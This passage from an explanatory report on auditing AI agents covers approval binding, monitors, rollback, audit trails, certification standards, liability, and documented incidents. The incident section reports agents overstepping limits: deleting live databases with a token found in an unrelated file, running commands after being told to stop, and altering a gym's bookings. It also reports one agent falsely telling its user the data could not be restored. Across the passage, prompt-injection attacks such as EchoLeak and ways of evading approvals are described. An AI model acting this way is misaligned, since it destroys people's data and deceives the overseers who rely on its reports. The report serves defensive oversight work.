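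IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and praises a Tencent coding agent that explains complicated commands in plain language. An explanation helps an approver who cannot read the command, but if the agent writes the explanation, the approver needs to see the command too.

Ana must also answer through a channel that neither the agent nor its attackers can use. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from a red-team study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. The stranger who had requested the reset gave both confirmations in the same conversation.

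### Binding the approval to one call

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) already deals with a similar problem in European payments. It requires that a person approving an online payment be made aware of the amount and the payee. The approval produces a code that works once, and any change to the amount or payee invalidates it. For a batch, the code has to match the total and the list of payees. Swapping the amounts for two suppliers on Ana's list would change neither, so the furniture maker should tie the approval to each supplier's amount.

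Kodathala and colleagues extend the idea to every argument of a tool call. Their design relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from data and changes if the data changes.

1. The agent proposes a call. A gateway, which is a program on a separate machine, stores the call and computes its hash.
2. The gateway shows Ana the stored call, and her phone signs the hash together with a single-use number.
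3. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored call. If the agent has meanwhile sent different arguments, the gateway refuses.

Common tools for building agents often don't ensure that the approved action is the one that runs. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of these tools and could test this protection in eight approval mechanisms. In four, another program could change the action after it was approved. With LangGraph and Agno, for instance, whoever resumed a paused run could substitute new arguments.

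Even with single-use tokens, one approval can authorise several executions if an agent retries after a lost reply, as *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes. Suppose the bank pays the timber merchant but its confirmation never arrives. The agent tries again, and the harness issues a fresh token for the payment Ana already approved. To prevent this, the company must count executions per approval in a store that survives restarts. *Agenra* (2026) takes a cautious approach and uses up the approval even when the tool fails. Ana would then have to check with the bank before approving a second attempt.

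Approvals can also go out of date. If Ana approves a payment at 9:05 and the warehouse sends the boards back at 9:20, the harness should not pay at 9:25. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore has the software compare the approval with the current state of the case just before it acts.

IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when nobody answers the approval request, or when the action is of a new kind that no approval policy covers. In the design of *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent receives a notice that approval is pending and can continue with other work. But an agent that doesn't have to wait can also overwhelm the approver with requests. In five of the tools that Kodathala and colleagues audited, one model response could raise 20 requests at once. Their own gateway allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals.

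### Three kinds of monitor

A person cannot watch every call, so companies also use monitors, software that watches the agent's actions and blocks them or raises an alert.

| Kind of monitor | How it decides | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Compares actions with limits that people wrote | Ten payments in one minute | The €600 discount |
| Anomaly detection | Learns what past runs look like and flags departures | Four invoices in a week from a supplier that bills monthly | A fraud the size of a normal invoice |
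| Second model as judge | Reads the instructions, the context and the proposed call | An email that contradicts the invoice | An email that fools both models |

Fixed rules are the easiest to test and to explain to an auditor. They can also cover sequences of actions, as the payment policy does. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) outlines a monitor that lets an agent use either of two permissions but, once the agent has used one, blocks or logs its use of the other. The paper evaluates only removing permissions in advance, which also removed some that tasks legitimately needed.

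A second model could catch the discount by comparing what two documents mean. But it would have to read the supplier's emails, so hidden instructions may fool it too. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for runtime checks, therefore uses a model's output only as evidence. The second model might flag a conflict between the supplier's messages and the invoice, and a fixed rule would then refer the payment to Ana. An attacker who fooled the model could suppress that warning but not override the rule on accounts.

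The specification defines eight points for checks, including before and after each tool call. A check can return a verdict of allow, warn, deny or escalate, and the specification also covers what should happen if a check itself fails. Only a check before the call can prevent an irreversible action. A check after the call can still stop a harmful result, such as an order record that contains planted instructions, from reaching the model.

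Blocking an action prevents harm but also stops legitimate work when the monitor is wrong, whereas an alert lets the work continue but depends on someone reading it. IMDA suggests matching the response to the risk, so that staff review minor alerts on a schedule while serious ones halt the agent until a person has reviewed them. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) adds the option of rewriting a call. For example, a monitor could turn a doubtful payment into an approval request.

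Monitors also need to detect when the agent skips a required action. The furniture maker's instructions require an email to Ana about every invoice that does not match an order. If the agent does not send it, there is no harmful call to block, and the supplier goes unpaid. To catch this, the monitor needs a list of outstanding duties to check before the run ends.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

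If an employee types "stop" to an agent that pays a company's suppliers, the message only adds text to the model's context, and the model may ignore it. The stop control has to make the harness refuse further tool calls, including calls from any other agents the first one has started. The company then revokes the agent's access tokens in case another program is using them. It also needs another way to pay its suppliers while the agent is stopped, and IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do work that an agent has taken over.

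Undoing what the agent has already done is harder. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, explain that deleting steps from the agent's conversation does not reverse a file change or unsend a message. A complete rollback restores the files and databases, the conversation, the saved notes and any temporary data on the server that runs the model. That server may store calculations from earlier text to save time. In tests they cite, stored calculations from a cancelled branch of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text had been removed. Rebuilding the calculations fixed every case.

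Backups help only if the agent cannot alter or delete them. The furniture maker should keep copies of its order database and the agent's notes under a separate account that the agent has no credentials for. A rollback must not reset the count of used approvals, because in five of the approval mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested, restoring an earlier state of the run made a used approval valid again, so the action could run twice.

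Restoring a backup can't recover money that has left the bank, so the company may prefer to hold payments briefly before sending them. Shah and Kathrotia report that holding external actions in a staging area to be reviewed reduced irreversible mistakes. If the company held the invoice agent's payments until 4 p.m., Ana could cancel a bad one before then.

### What the audit trail records

An audit trail is the stored record of what the agent read, decided and did, and under whose authority. Shah and Kathrotia propose one record format with six groups of fields. The record of the €4,180 payment might contain:

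| Fields | Contents for this payment |
|---|---|
| Event | Tool call, step 3 of this run, 09:12:04 by the harness's clock, hash of the previous record |
| Actor and authority | The invoice agent acting for Ana, approval number 5518, executed once |
| Inputs | Identifiers and hashes of the supplier's email (untrusted) and the order record (trusted) |
| Outputs | Hash and label of the bank's confirmation, with a pointer to the full text |
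| Checks | Payment policy passed (fixed rule), no conflict found (model), and the instructions in force |
| Saved states | Identifiers of the matching copies of the database, conversation and notes |

The harness should make such a record whenever information moves, as well as when the agent calls a tool. Suppose Ana tells the agent not to pay the timber merchant until they have settled the dispute. The harness later shortens the context, its summary omits her instruction, and the agent pays. A log of tool calls would show only a permitted payment, so an auditor would need a record of the summary to see that the instruction was lost there. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summaries kept on average only 17% of users' constraints.

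They tested their format on 240 runs, half of them with a planted fault. The full records identified the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls. The format was designed to expose these kinds of fault, so the rate in live use could be much lower. The records were small, at about 524 bytes each. If each of the furniture maker's 20,000 runs a year produced 20 records, a year's records would take up about 210 megabytes, not counting the full texts.

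The harness must write the records, because the agent's own account is unreliable, and the agent must have no means of changing them. A hijacked agent with write access could delete the evidence. Hash-chaining makes later tampering visible. If *r*ᵢ is the content of record *i* and H is the hash function, each record stores

*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose somebody edits record 212 so that a payment to the account ending in 9914 appears to have gone to the one ending in 2206. The hash of record 212 no longer matches the copy in record 213. To hide the edit, the forger would have to recompute every later hash. Anyone who can rewrite the whole store can do that, or can delete the most recent records, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider such as its auditor. Hash-chaining also cannot reveal an action that the harness never recorded. To find such actions, the auditor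 has to compare the trail with the bank's own ledger.

### Traces that a program can check and replay

Reading thousands of records by hand is slow. Paduraru and colleagues propose attaching contracts, which are conditions that a program can test, to the trail. Some apply to a single step, such as "the account is the one on file". Others apply to the run so far, such as "the agent looked up the same order no more than three steps before the payment". The program checks the contracts as the run proceeds and reports the first step at which one fails. That step may come well before the visible damage. For example, a false note about bank details would break a contract on saved notes a month before the payment that relied on it.

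The design by Paduraru and colleagues also stores what a tester needs to repeat a run, including the random seed used for the model's sampling and the results the tools returned. The replay uses these stored results instead of calling the real tools, which would pay the supplier again. After changing a rule, the furniture maker could replay last month's bad payment to see whether the new rule stops it. The replay is exact only until the new version acts differently, because the record has no results for calls the old version never made. The model's outputs are also worth storing, because a hosted model may not return the same text for the same seed. Paduraru and colleagues have not yet reported how well the method works in practice.

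### What the auditor tests at run time

To test the gates and monitors, the auditor plants harmful actions among ordinary ones and counts how many each control catches. The planted actions should include a payment to the wrong account, a payment whose arguments change after approval, a payment that reuses an earlier approval, and a payment whose approval request nobody answers. All of them go to a dummy bank. Ana should not know which requests are planted. The auditor also counts the legitimate payments that the controls stop.

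The auditor then measures the time from the first harmful call to the last one that executes after someone notices and presses stop. If the agent makes one unapproved €500 payment each minute and stopping it takes 20 minutes, the company could lose €10,000, or €5,000 with the daily limit. The auditor should run the test on a busy day, with other agents running, and once when Ana is away.

To test recovery, the auditor tries to delete the backups using the agent's credentials, which should fail. The auditor then restores the backups to a separate copy of the system. The restored copy should contain the right orders and notes, and approvals that Ana has already used should not become usable again. The company should also be able to list every payment and email that the restoration did not undo.

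Finally, the auditor picks one past payment at random and gives its audit trail to somebody who had no part in the payment. Without questioning the agent or the staff, that person should be able to work out what the agent had read, which checks the payment passed, what Ana saw on her phone and what she approved. The auditor compares these findings with the bank's ledger and the original emails. The auditor also alters one record in a copy of the trail and deletes the last few records from another copy, to confirm that the company's own checks detect both changes.

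## The case for auditing the organisation that runs the agent

Suppose an outside firm tests the invoice agent in March and cannot make it pay a stranger. In April the company moves the agent to a new model. In May a developer connects a tool that edits supplier records, and in June Ana goes on leave and no one takes over her approvals. The March result no longer describes the agent the company is running. Many auditors, standards bodies and regulators therefore also examine how the company runs the agent: who answers for it, what the company records, and how it handles changes.

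Deloitte's *The Role of Assurance in an Agentic Ecosystem* takes a strong form of this view. The firm expects its more advanced clients to automate their own technical tests, leaving outside firms to check the framework that governs the agents. Deloitte sells that kind of checking, so its forecast is partly marketing. The firm concedes that no method for assuring agents has been universally adopted.

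### Ownership, records and changes

At the furniture maker, the auditor would start by asking who accepted the agent's remaining risk and who is allowed to switch the agent off. If the finance and IT departments each name the other, the auditor has found a fault without running the agent.

The auditor would then list every change to the agent since the last audit, using the code repository and the model maker's release notes because the company's change log may be incomplete. The auditor would check whether each change was approved and whether the relevant tests were rerun. The tool that edits supplier records deserves particular attention because it can change which accounts the payment policy accepts.

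The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* similarly instructs auditors to inspect the plans for adding AI components, look for records of red teaming by independent specialists, and confirm that an independent audit takes place at least every 12 months and after significant changes.

### What an auditor can vouch for

An opinion on the design of a control means that the control would work if the company applied it. An opinion on its operation means that the company did apply it and it worked. An opinion can cover one date or a period, usually of several months.

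Take a rule that the company must repeat its hijacking tests after every change. To judge the design on 30 June, the auditor reads the procedure and confirms that the tests exist. To judge its operation since January, the auditor picks some of the changes made in those months and looks for the test results. Suppose there were 40 changes and the company skipped the tests for 4 of them. The chance that a random sample of 10 misses all four is

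C(36, 10) / C(40, 10) ≈ 0.30

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A sample of 20 would miss them about 5% of the time. A program with access to the records could check all 40.

An auditor's access also limits the opinion they can give. An auditor who can only send the agent emails may catch it making a bad payment, but cannot confirm that the permission check covers every payment. Confirming this requires access to the code, the configuration and the logs.

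The auditor may also check someone else's tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes assessments that apply independent methods from "confirmatory" ones, which examine whether the developer's own assessment supports its conclusions. A confirmatory assessor might repeat the tests or review the method. But repeating weak tests can confirm a misleading result. An assessor who reran only the older attacks in CAISI's 2025 study would have missed how easily new ones hijacked the agent.

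### ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, an accredited body conducts the audit in two stages. Stage 1 covers the system's documents and design, and stage 2 covers how well it operates. The certificate lasts three years, with annual checks. The evidence is mainly risk assessments, internal audits and records showing that staff follow the procedures. The standard doesn't require anyone to test the agent by attacking it. In principle, the furniture maker could hold a certificate while `create_payment` still accepted any account number, as long as the company had assessed that risk and a responsible manager had accepted it.

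In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant assesses a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, using criteria from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). BriefGlance's *Voltaire's SOC 2 Audit Sets New Security Bar for AI in Insurance* explains that a Type 1 report assesses controls at one point in time, while a Type 2 report evaluates how they operated over a period. For a Type 2 report on the invoice agent, the accountant might sample access lists, change approvals and records of revoked credentials. Many companies also commission test attacks on their systems, but SOC 2 does not require these to include attempts to hijack an agent.

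*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that an October draft of the criteria would add "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and data poisoning. The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. Points of focus guide the accountant's judgement and are not separate requirements, so a SOC 2 report could still omit a hijacking test.

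AIUC-1 is a standard from a private firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and covers a particular agent. Schellman, which audits against the standard, describes three steps: AIUC staff help the audited company fix gaps in its policies and technical controls; AIUC then attacks the agent with prompt injections and attempts to cause data leaks or unsafe tool calls; and an independent auditor reviews the evidence. Sensiba, another audit firm, says the auditor must examine the production code, configuration and logs.

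One of the standard's requirements is close to the tests a red teamer would want. Myctrl.tools' copy of it, *Third-party testing of tool calls*, requires outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists further quarterly tests of harmful and out-of-scope outputs, and an alert that sends high-risk outputs to a person.

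| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | Controls over a company's information systems | A particular agent |
| Main evidence | Policies, risk assessments, proof that staff follow them | The company's description of its controls and the accountant's tests of them | Code, configuration, logs, policies and attack results |
| Time covered | Three-year certificate with annual checks | One date or a period of months | Annual audit with quarterly tests |
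| Must anyone attack the agent? | No | No | Yes |

Large companies have begun to use AIUC-1. KPMG (2026) announced in August that an agent that interviews its staff about their expertise had been certified after more than 900 technical tests. Because of what the agent does, the result has little bearing on payments. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risk. Sensiba says that certification involves thousands of adversarial prompts. The two counts are hard to compare because one test may use several prompts. Neither count shows how many attacks were independent or how skilled the attackers were.

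The accounting profession has also adopted the scheme. In October the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell (2026), *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. In November BlackLine, the example closest to the furniture maker, said it was the first agentic platform for financial operations to earn AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell (2026), *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

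### What governments ask for

Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI is voluntary. Its four parts cover limiting risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. The part on accountability matters most to an organisational auditor, since several companies may have supplied pieces of one agent. The furniture maker should be able to show which supplier has to fix a faulty tool, and who at the furniture maker will notice if the supplier doesn't.

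The Australian Government has published a more specific list in an addendum to its AI technical standard for agencies. Under statement AGT.6, agencies must test agents against unexpected inputs and ensure that the agents stay within their access controls. They must also evaluate whether an agent picks the right tool, passes it accurate parameters, and stores and retrieves information correctly. Agencies must repeat the validation periodically. For the invoice agent, a parameter test would compare the account number in each call to `create_payment` with the one on file.

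However, AGT.6 sets no pass mark and does not specify whether the tester must be independent. It also includes having agents evaluate their own output in a second stage of reasoning, which may catch an arithmetic error but is weak protection against hijacking.

In the US, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, supports industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on security and identity. Its guidelines will be voluntary, and so far it has mostly published consultations and early guidance. In January NIST asked how anyone could assess the security of a particular agent, and what documentation from model makers would help. The law firm Pillsbury reported that NIST invited companies in finance, health care and education to listening sessions. NIST then published papers on agent identity. An auditor can draw questions from them but cannot certify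 an agent against them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties, but the strictest apply only to high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants or deciding whether a person gets credit. A high-risk system must record events automatically, and the organisation using it must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The people who oversee the system must understand its limits, be able to override and stop it, and stay aware that they may rely on it too readily. The system must also be robust enough for its purpose and resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the furniture maker would probably have none of these duties.

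The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of its duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An auditor should confirm which date applies to a system before treating the duties as binding.

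Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale or order its withdrawal. It can also fine the model's developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to the company that developed the invoice agent's model, but not to the furniture maker's decision to connect that model to a payment tool with no limits.

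### Who pays for the agent's mistakes

An agent cannot own money or be sued, so a court has to decide which person or company pays. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract for a company even if no employee reviewed the transaction. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Its decision does not bind other courts, but the furniture maker would probably have trouble disowning a promise its agent emailed to a supplier.

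Recovering the loss from whoever supplied the model or the tool is harder. The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation for harm such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data. A company that paid €4,180 to a fraudster would have to rely on its contracts instead, which may cap what the supplier owes. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI.

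Some American lawmakers want to make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would do this. Congress has not passed it, so an auditor should not count it as protection for anyone the agent harms today.

### Checking the claims continuously

If agents change every week, an annual audit will miss most of the versions that run. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes borrowing a method from cybersecurity, where programs continuously monitor whether controls work. TAIP breaks a claim about a system into objectives that software can check, and links each objective to a source of evidence.

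For the invoice agent, the claim might be that it pays only accounts on file. One audit cycle would then run as follows:

1. **Scope.** The company defines the claim, names the bank's ledger and the supplier list as evidence, and sets the acceptable number of wrong accounts at zero.
2. **Test.** A program collects the last hour's payments and the matching supplier records.
3. **Evaluate.** The program counts the payments whose account differs from the one on file.
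4. **Verify.** It compares the count with the threshold of zero.
5. **Validate.** It assesses the result against the criteria from the first step, and records a pass or fail with the evidence attached.

A schedule or an event, such as a model update, starts the cycle again. The company can combine the results to assess the whole agent, and then all its AI systems. Lupo and colleagues compare this to a supermarket bill, which reduces many items to one total. A failed claim about payments should fail the whole agent, so the total should not be an average, which could hide that failure.

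To see whether existing methods could support this, Lupo and colleagues screened about 19,000 publications and selected 13 frameworks for auditing AI. They rated each from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit. A level 4 framework needs reusable definitions of its claims, a continuous supply of evidence, and audit logic that a program can run. None of the 13 reached that level in all three areas. NIST's widely used AI Risk Management Framework scored 0 on audit, because it gives a vocabulary for measuring risk but no procedure for turning the measurements into a verdict.

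TAIP reached level 4, but on a benchmark that its creators also designed. They demonstrated the method by applying one of Australia's AI guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The demonstration shows how to connect a policy to evidence, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions the checks would catch in an agent under attack.

Continuous checks can also miss problems that no claim covers. When the timber merchant invoices the full price despite the €600 discount, the program still records a pass because the payment goes to the account on file. The auditor should also get the ledger directly from the bank, in case a dishonest manager has edited the company's copy.

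### Sound paperwork and a weak agent

Red teamers object that a company can pass an organisational audit with an agent that is easy to hijack. Suppose the furniture maker retests its agent on the same 300 doctored invoices after each change and files the results. An auditor could truthfully report that the change control works as designed. But if all 300 invoices use a trick that doesn't work on current models, a new trick may still hijack the agent.

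Defenders of organisational audits can answer that somebody has to notice when the attacks are out of date, which is a matter of governance. An auditor can require new attacks and ask for evidence of the red team's skill, such as whether it found a weakness the company had planted. But an accountant may not be able to judge that evidence, so the audit team needs someone who has attacked agents. AIUC-1 partly answers the objection by requiring quarterly attack tests for certification. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who writes about compliance schemes, advises buyers to request the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

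Buyers who want to judge the tests for themselves often find little published about them. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues released in early 2026, examined public information about 30 prominent agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety test results, and 23 had no public information about third-party testing. Some of those developers may have run tests and kept the results private, but a customer could not distinguish them from developers who had run none.

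### Auditors who depend on their clients

A company normally chooses and pays its own auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing business to a lenient one. This pressure to be lenient is more dangerous when software makes audits fast and uniform. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the compliance start-up Delve of fabricating evidence and drafting conclusions that auditors approved without scrutiny (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposed evidence consisted of standard templates.

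The AICPA's Peer Review Board has been monitoring firms that produce many SOC 2 reports, including those that use outside platforms. According to the Journal of Accountancy, one risk the board identified is that a firm may give different clients identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. An auditor who used the same template for the furniture maker and a payroll company might never ask where the invoice agent gets its account numbers.

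Accountants reply that they already work under rules on independence, and that licensing bodies can discipline those who break them. The Journal of Accountancy presents this as a reason for accountants to evaluate AI systems, though its publisher is the AICPA, whose members would get the work. Licensing gives accountants something to lose, but it deters carelessness only if someone checks the audits, which is why the board's reviews matter.

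AIUC has a more complicated conflict of interest. It wrote the standard, and by Schellman's account it also helps companies fix their gaps and runs the attacks. Schellman stresses that it only assesses clients and does not advise them, but its independence does not extend to the attacks. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC itself recommends that "functionally independent" people review important AI uses. It also says that the conclusion should be specific to one deployment and be refreshed.

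Insurance could correct some of these incentives. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes loses money if it certifies a weak agent, whereas an ordinary auditor has usually collected its fee before anything goes wrong. This holds only to the extent that the certifier bears the losses itself. The correction is also slow, because an insurer learns which certificates were too generous by paying claims, and frauds against agents may be rare at first and then happen many at a time.

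The furniture maker can rely less on any certifier by checking what the certificate covers. If it bought an agent with an AIUC-1 certificate and connected its own `create_payment` tool, the certifier's attackers would never have seen the tool that moves the money. The company would need to test the agent with that tool itself, or pay someone with no stake in the sale to do it.

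## Do failures come from attackers or from the agent's own mistakes?

The furniture maker should spend its first day of testing on doctored invoices if attackers cause most losses, but on vague instructions, failed tool calls and missing records if the agent's own errors do. Some of those errors are unsanctioned actions, in which the agent goes beyond what its user or operator authorised without an attacker prompting it. Agents in real use have failed both because of attackers and through their own errors, though some of the published cases have been checked much more thoroughly than others.

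### Deleted data

In an early case, from July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a software hosting company. The agent had access to both the code and the live database. Lemkin told it to change nothing more without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but a rollback restored it. Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Until then, no control outside the model had enforced Lemkin's instruction.

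In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. Within nine seconds, the request had erased the live database and the backups on the same volume. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding later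 bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane created the token to add and remove web domains, received no warning that it could delete data, and maintains that Railway's tokens cannot be limited because every one is "effectively root". Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the token had access to everything in the account, and that Railway already offered narrower ones for a single workspace or a single project and environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious.

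Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens restrict where a program can act, but of the options Abdelwahab lists, only OAuth access comes with detailed permissions for what the program can do there. A token confined to staging should have protected the live database, but one confined to the live environment, which Crane may have needed for managing domains, might still have allowed the program to delete it.

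The loss was smaller than Crane first reported, because Railway later recovered the data. Railway's dashboard had always held deletions for 48 hours, but its programming interface carried them out at once. Other customers had the same problem. In a Railway forum thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a user asked Railway to restore a volume deleted eleven days before PocketOS's, and an employee replied that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

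The agent's written explanation, which Crane calls a confession, lists the safety rules the agent had broken. The model wrote it after the event, in answer to Crane's question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, and does not mention databases. Railway confirms the deletion request and the type of token, but the account of what the agent was doing beforehand comes from Crane. When the data came back, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement.

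Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A control outside the model had also failed. A Cursor employee admitted to a "critical bug" in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop the agent from changing anything until the user approves.

### A gym class and a television series

In August 2026 an Australian used an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal, a small loss for someone who had never agreed to deal with an agent. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) covers the resulting warning from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which relied on a report by ABC News.

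The missing check probably belonged on the gym's server, which should let customers change only their own bookings and only within the permitted period. The user could not have installed it. Whether a failure counts as a mistake or an attack can also depend on whose view is taken. The user would see an unsanctioned action by an assistant trying to help, while the gym would see an outsider's program tampering with its records. The furniture maker could be in the gym's position if a supplier's agent, told to get an invoice paid sooner, found a way to change the delivery date on an order.

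The television case may not have involved an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) notes that the claim came from unnamed sources. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed the loss of the edit and postponed the premiere from November to 2027, though the raw footage survived and editors could cut the series again. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation attributed the loss to human error and found no AI involvement, and that TV4's programme director said a backup had failed. TV4 has a reputation to protect, but a named spokesperson and a described investigation are better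 evidence than anonymous sources. The case should stay out of any count of agent failures unless somebody produces server logs that support the original claim.

### Attacks on AI tools

In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. The attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves that email along with internal documents. The instructions make Copilot put confidential text into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sends the text out when it tries to load the image, without the employee having to click on anything.

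In the EchoLeak demonstration, Copilot lacked an effective barrier between strangers' mail and private files. Microsoft had restricted which addresses could load, but the researchers found a Microsoft service on the permitted list that would forward the outgoing request. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that no customers had been affected.

Attackers caused real harm at Vercel, a company that hosts websites, in a breach that became public in April 2026. Kiteworks' *AI Agents*, a post from a security vendor, describes how they first compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool that a Vercel employee used, and then got into Vercel's internal systems through the access the employee had granted to the tool. On this account, the attackers had taken over a tool that already held valid permissions, so they did not need to fool a model with clever text. Narrower permissions would have given them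 less access.

By far the largest loss came in late October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's own investigation, reported by Futurism in November, the hackers prepared for months, including through sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

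Specialists differ on how much the AI mattered. In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's hijacked AI tool was the only new element and that every other step could have happened without AI. If Segal is right, the theft shows that criminals will use a victim's own AI tool when they find one, but such a well-prepared group might have found another way in and stolen the $6.3 billion without it.

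### What the collections count

Individual stories cannot show which kind of failure is more common, so several groups have collected many cases. Public databases mostly rely on the press. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page cites one report for its record of the PocketOS deletion. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news articles. One entry, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), covers both breaches that agents caused and attacks that criminals carried out using agents. Someone counting entries could not tell how many events this one covers or which ones involved an attacker.

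METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a more careful list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own capability tests, two from companies that shared them anonymously, and 24 from public documents. METR believes most of those 24 happened in real use. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide something. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

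Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from documents that Anthropic published about its own models, and three from OpenAI. This probably reflects how much Anthropic discloses more than how its models compare with others. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. The list includes only agents that acted against their users, so it cannot be used to estimate how often attackers were to blame.

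A much larger collection draws on ordinary users. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 reports from public posts, mainly on sites that software developers use. A language model sorted them, and nobody has verified the events. About 17% involve destructive actions and 7% unauthorised access, and a report can fall into more than one category. Most of the damage was slight:

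| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
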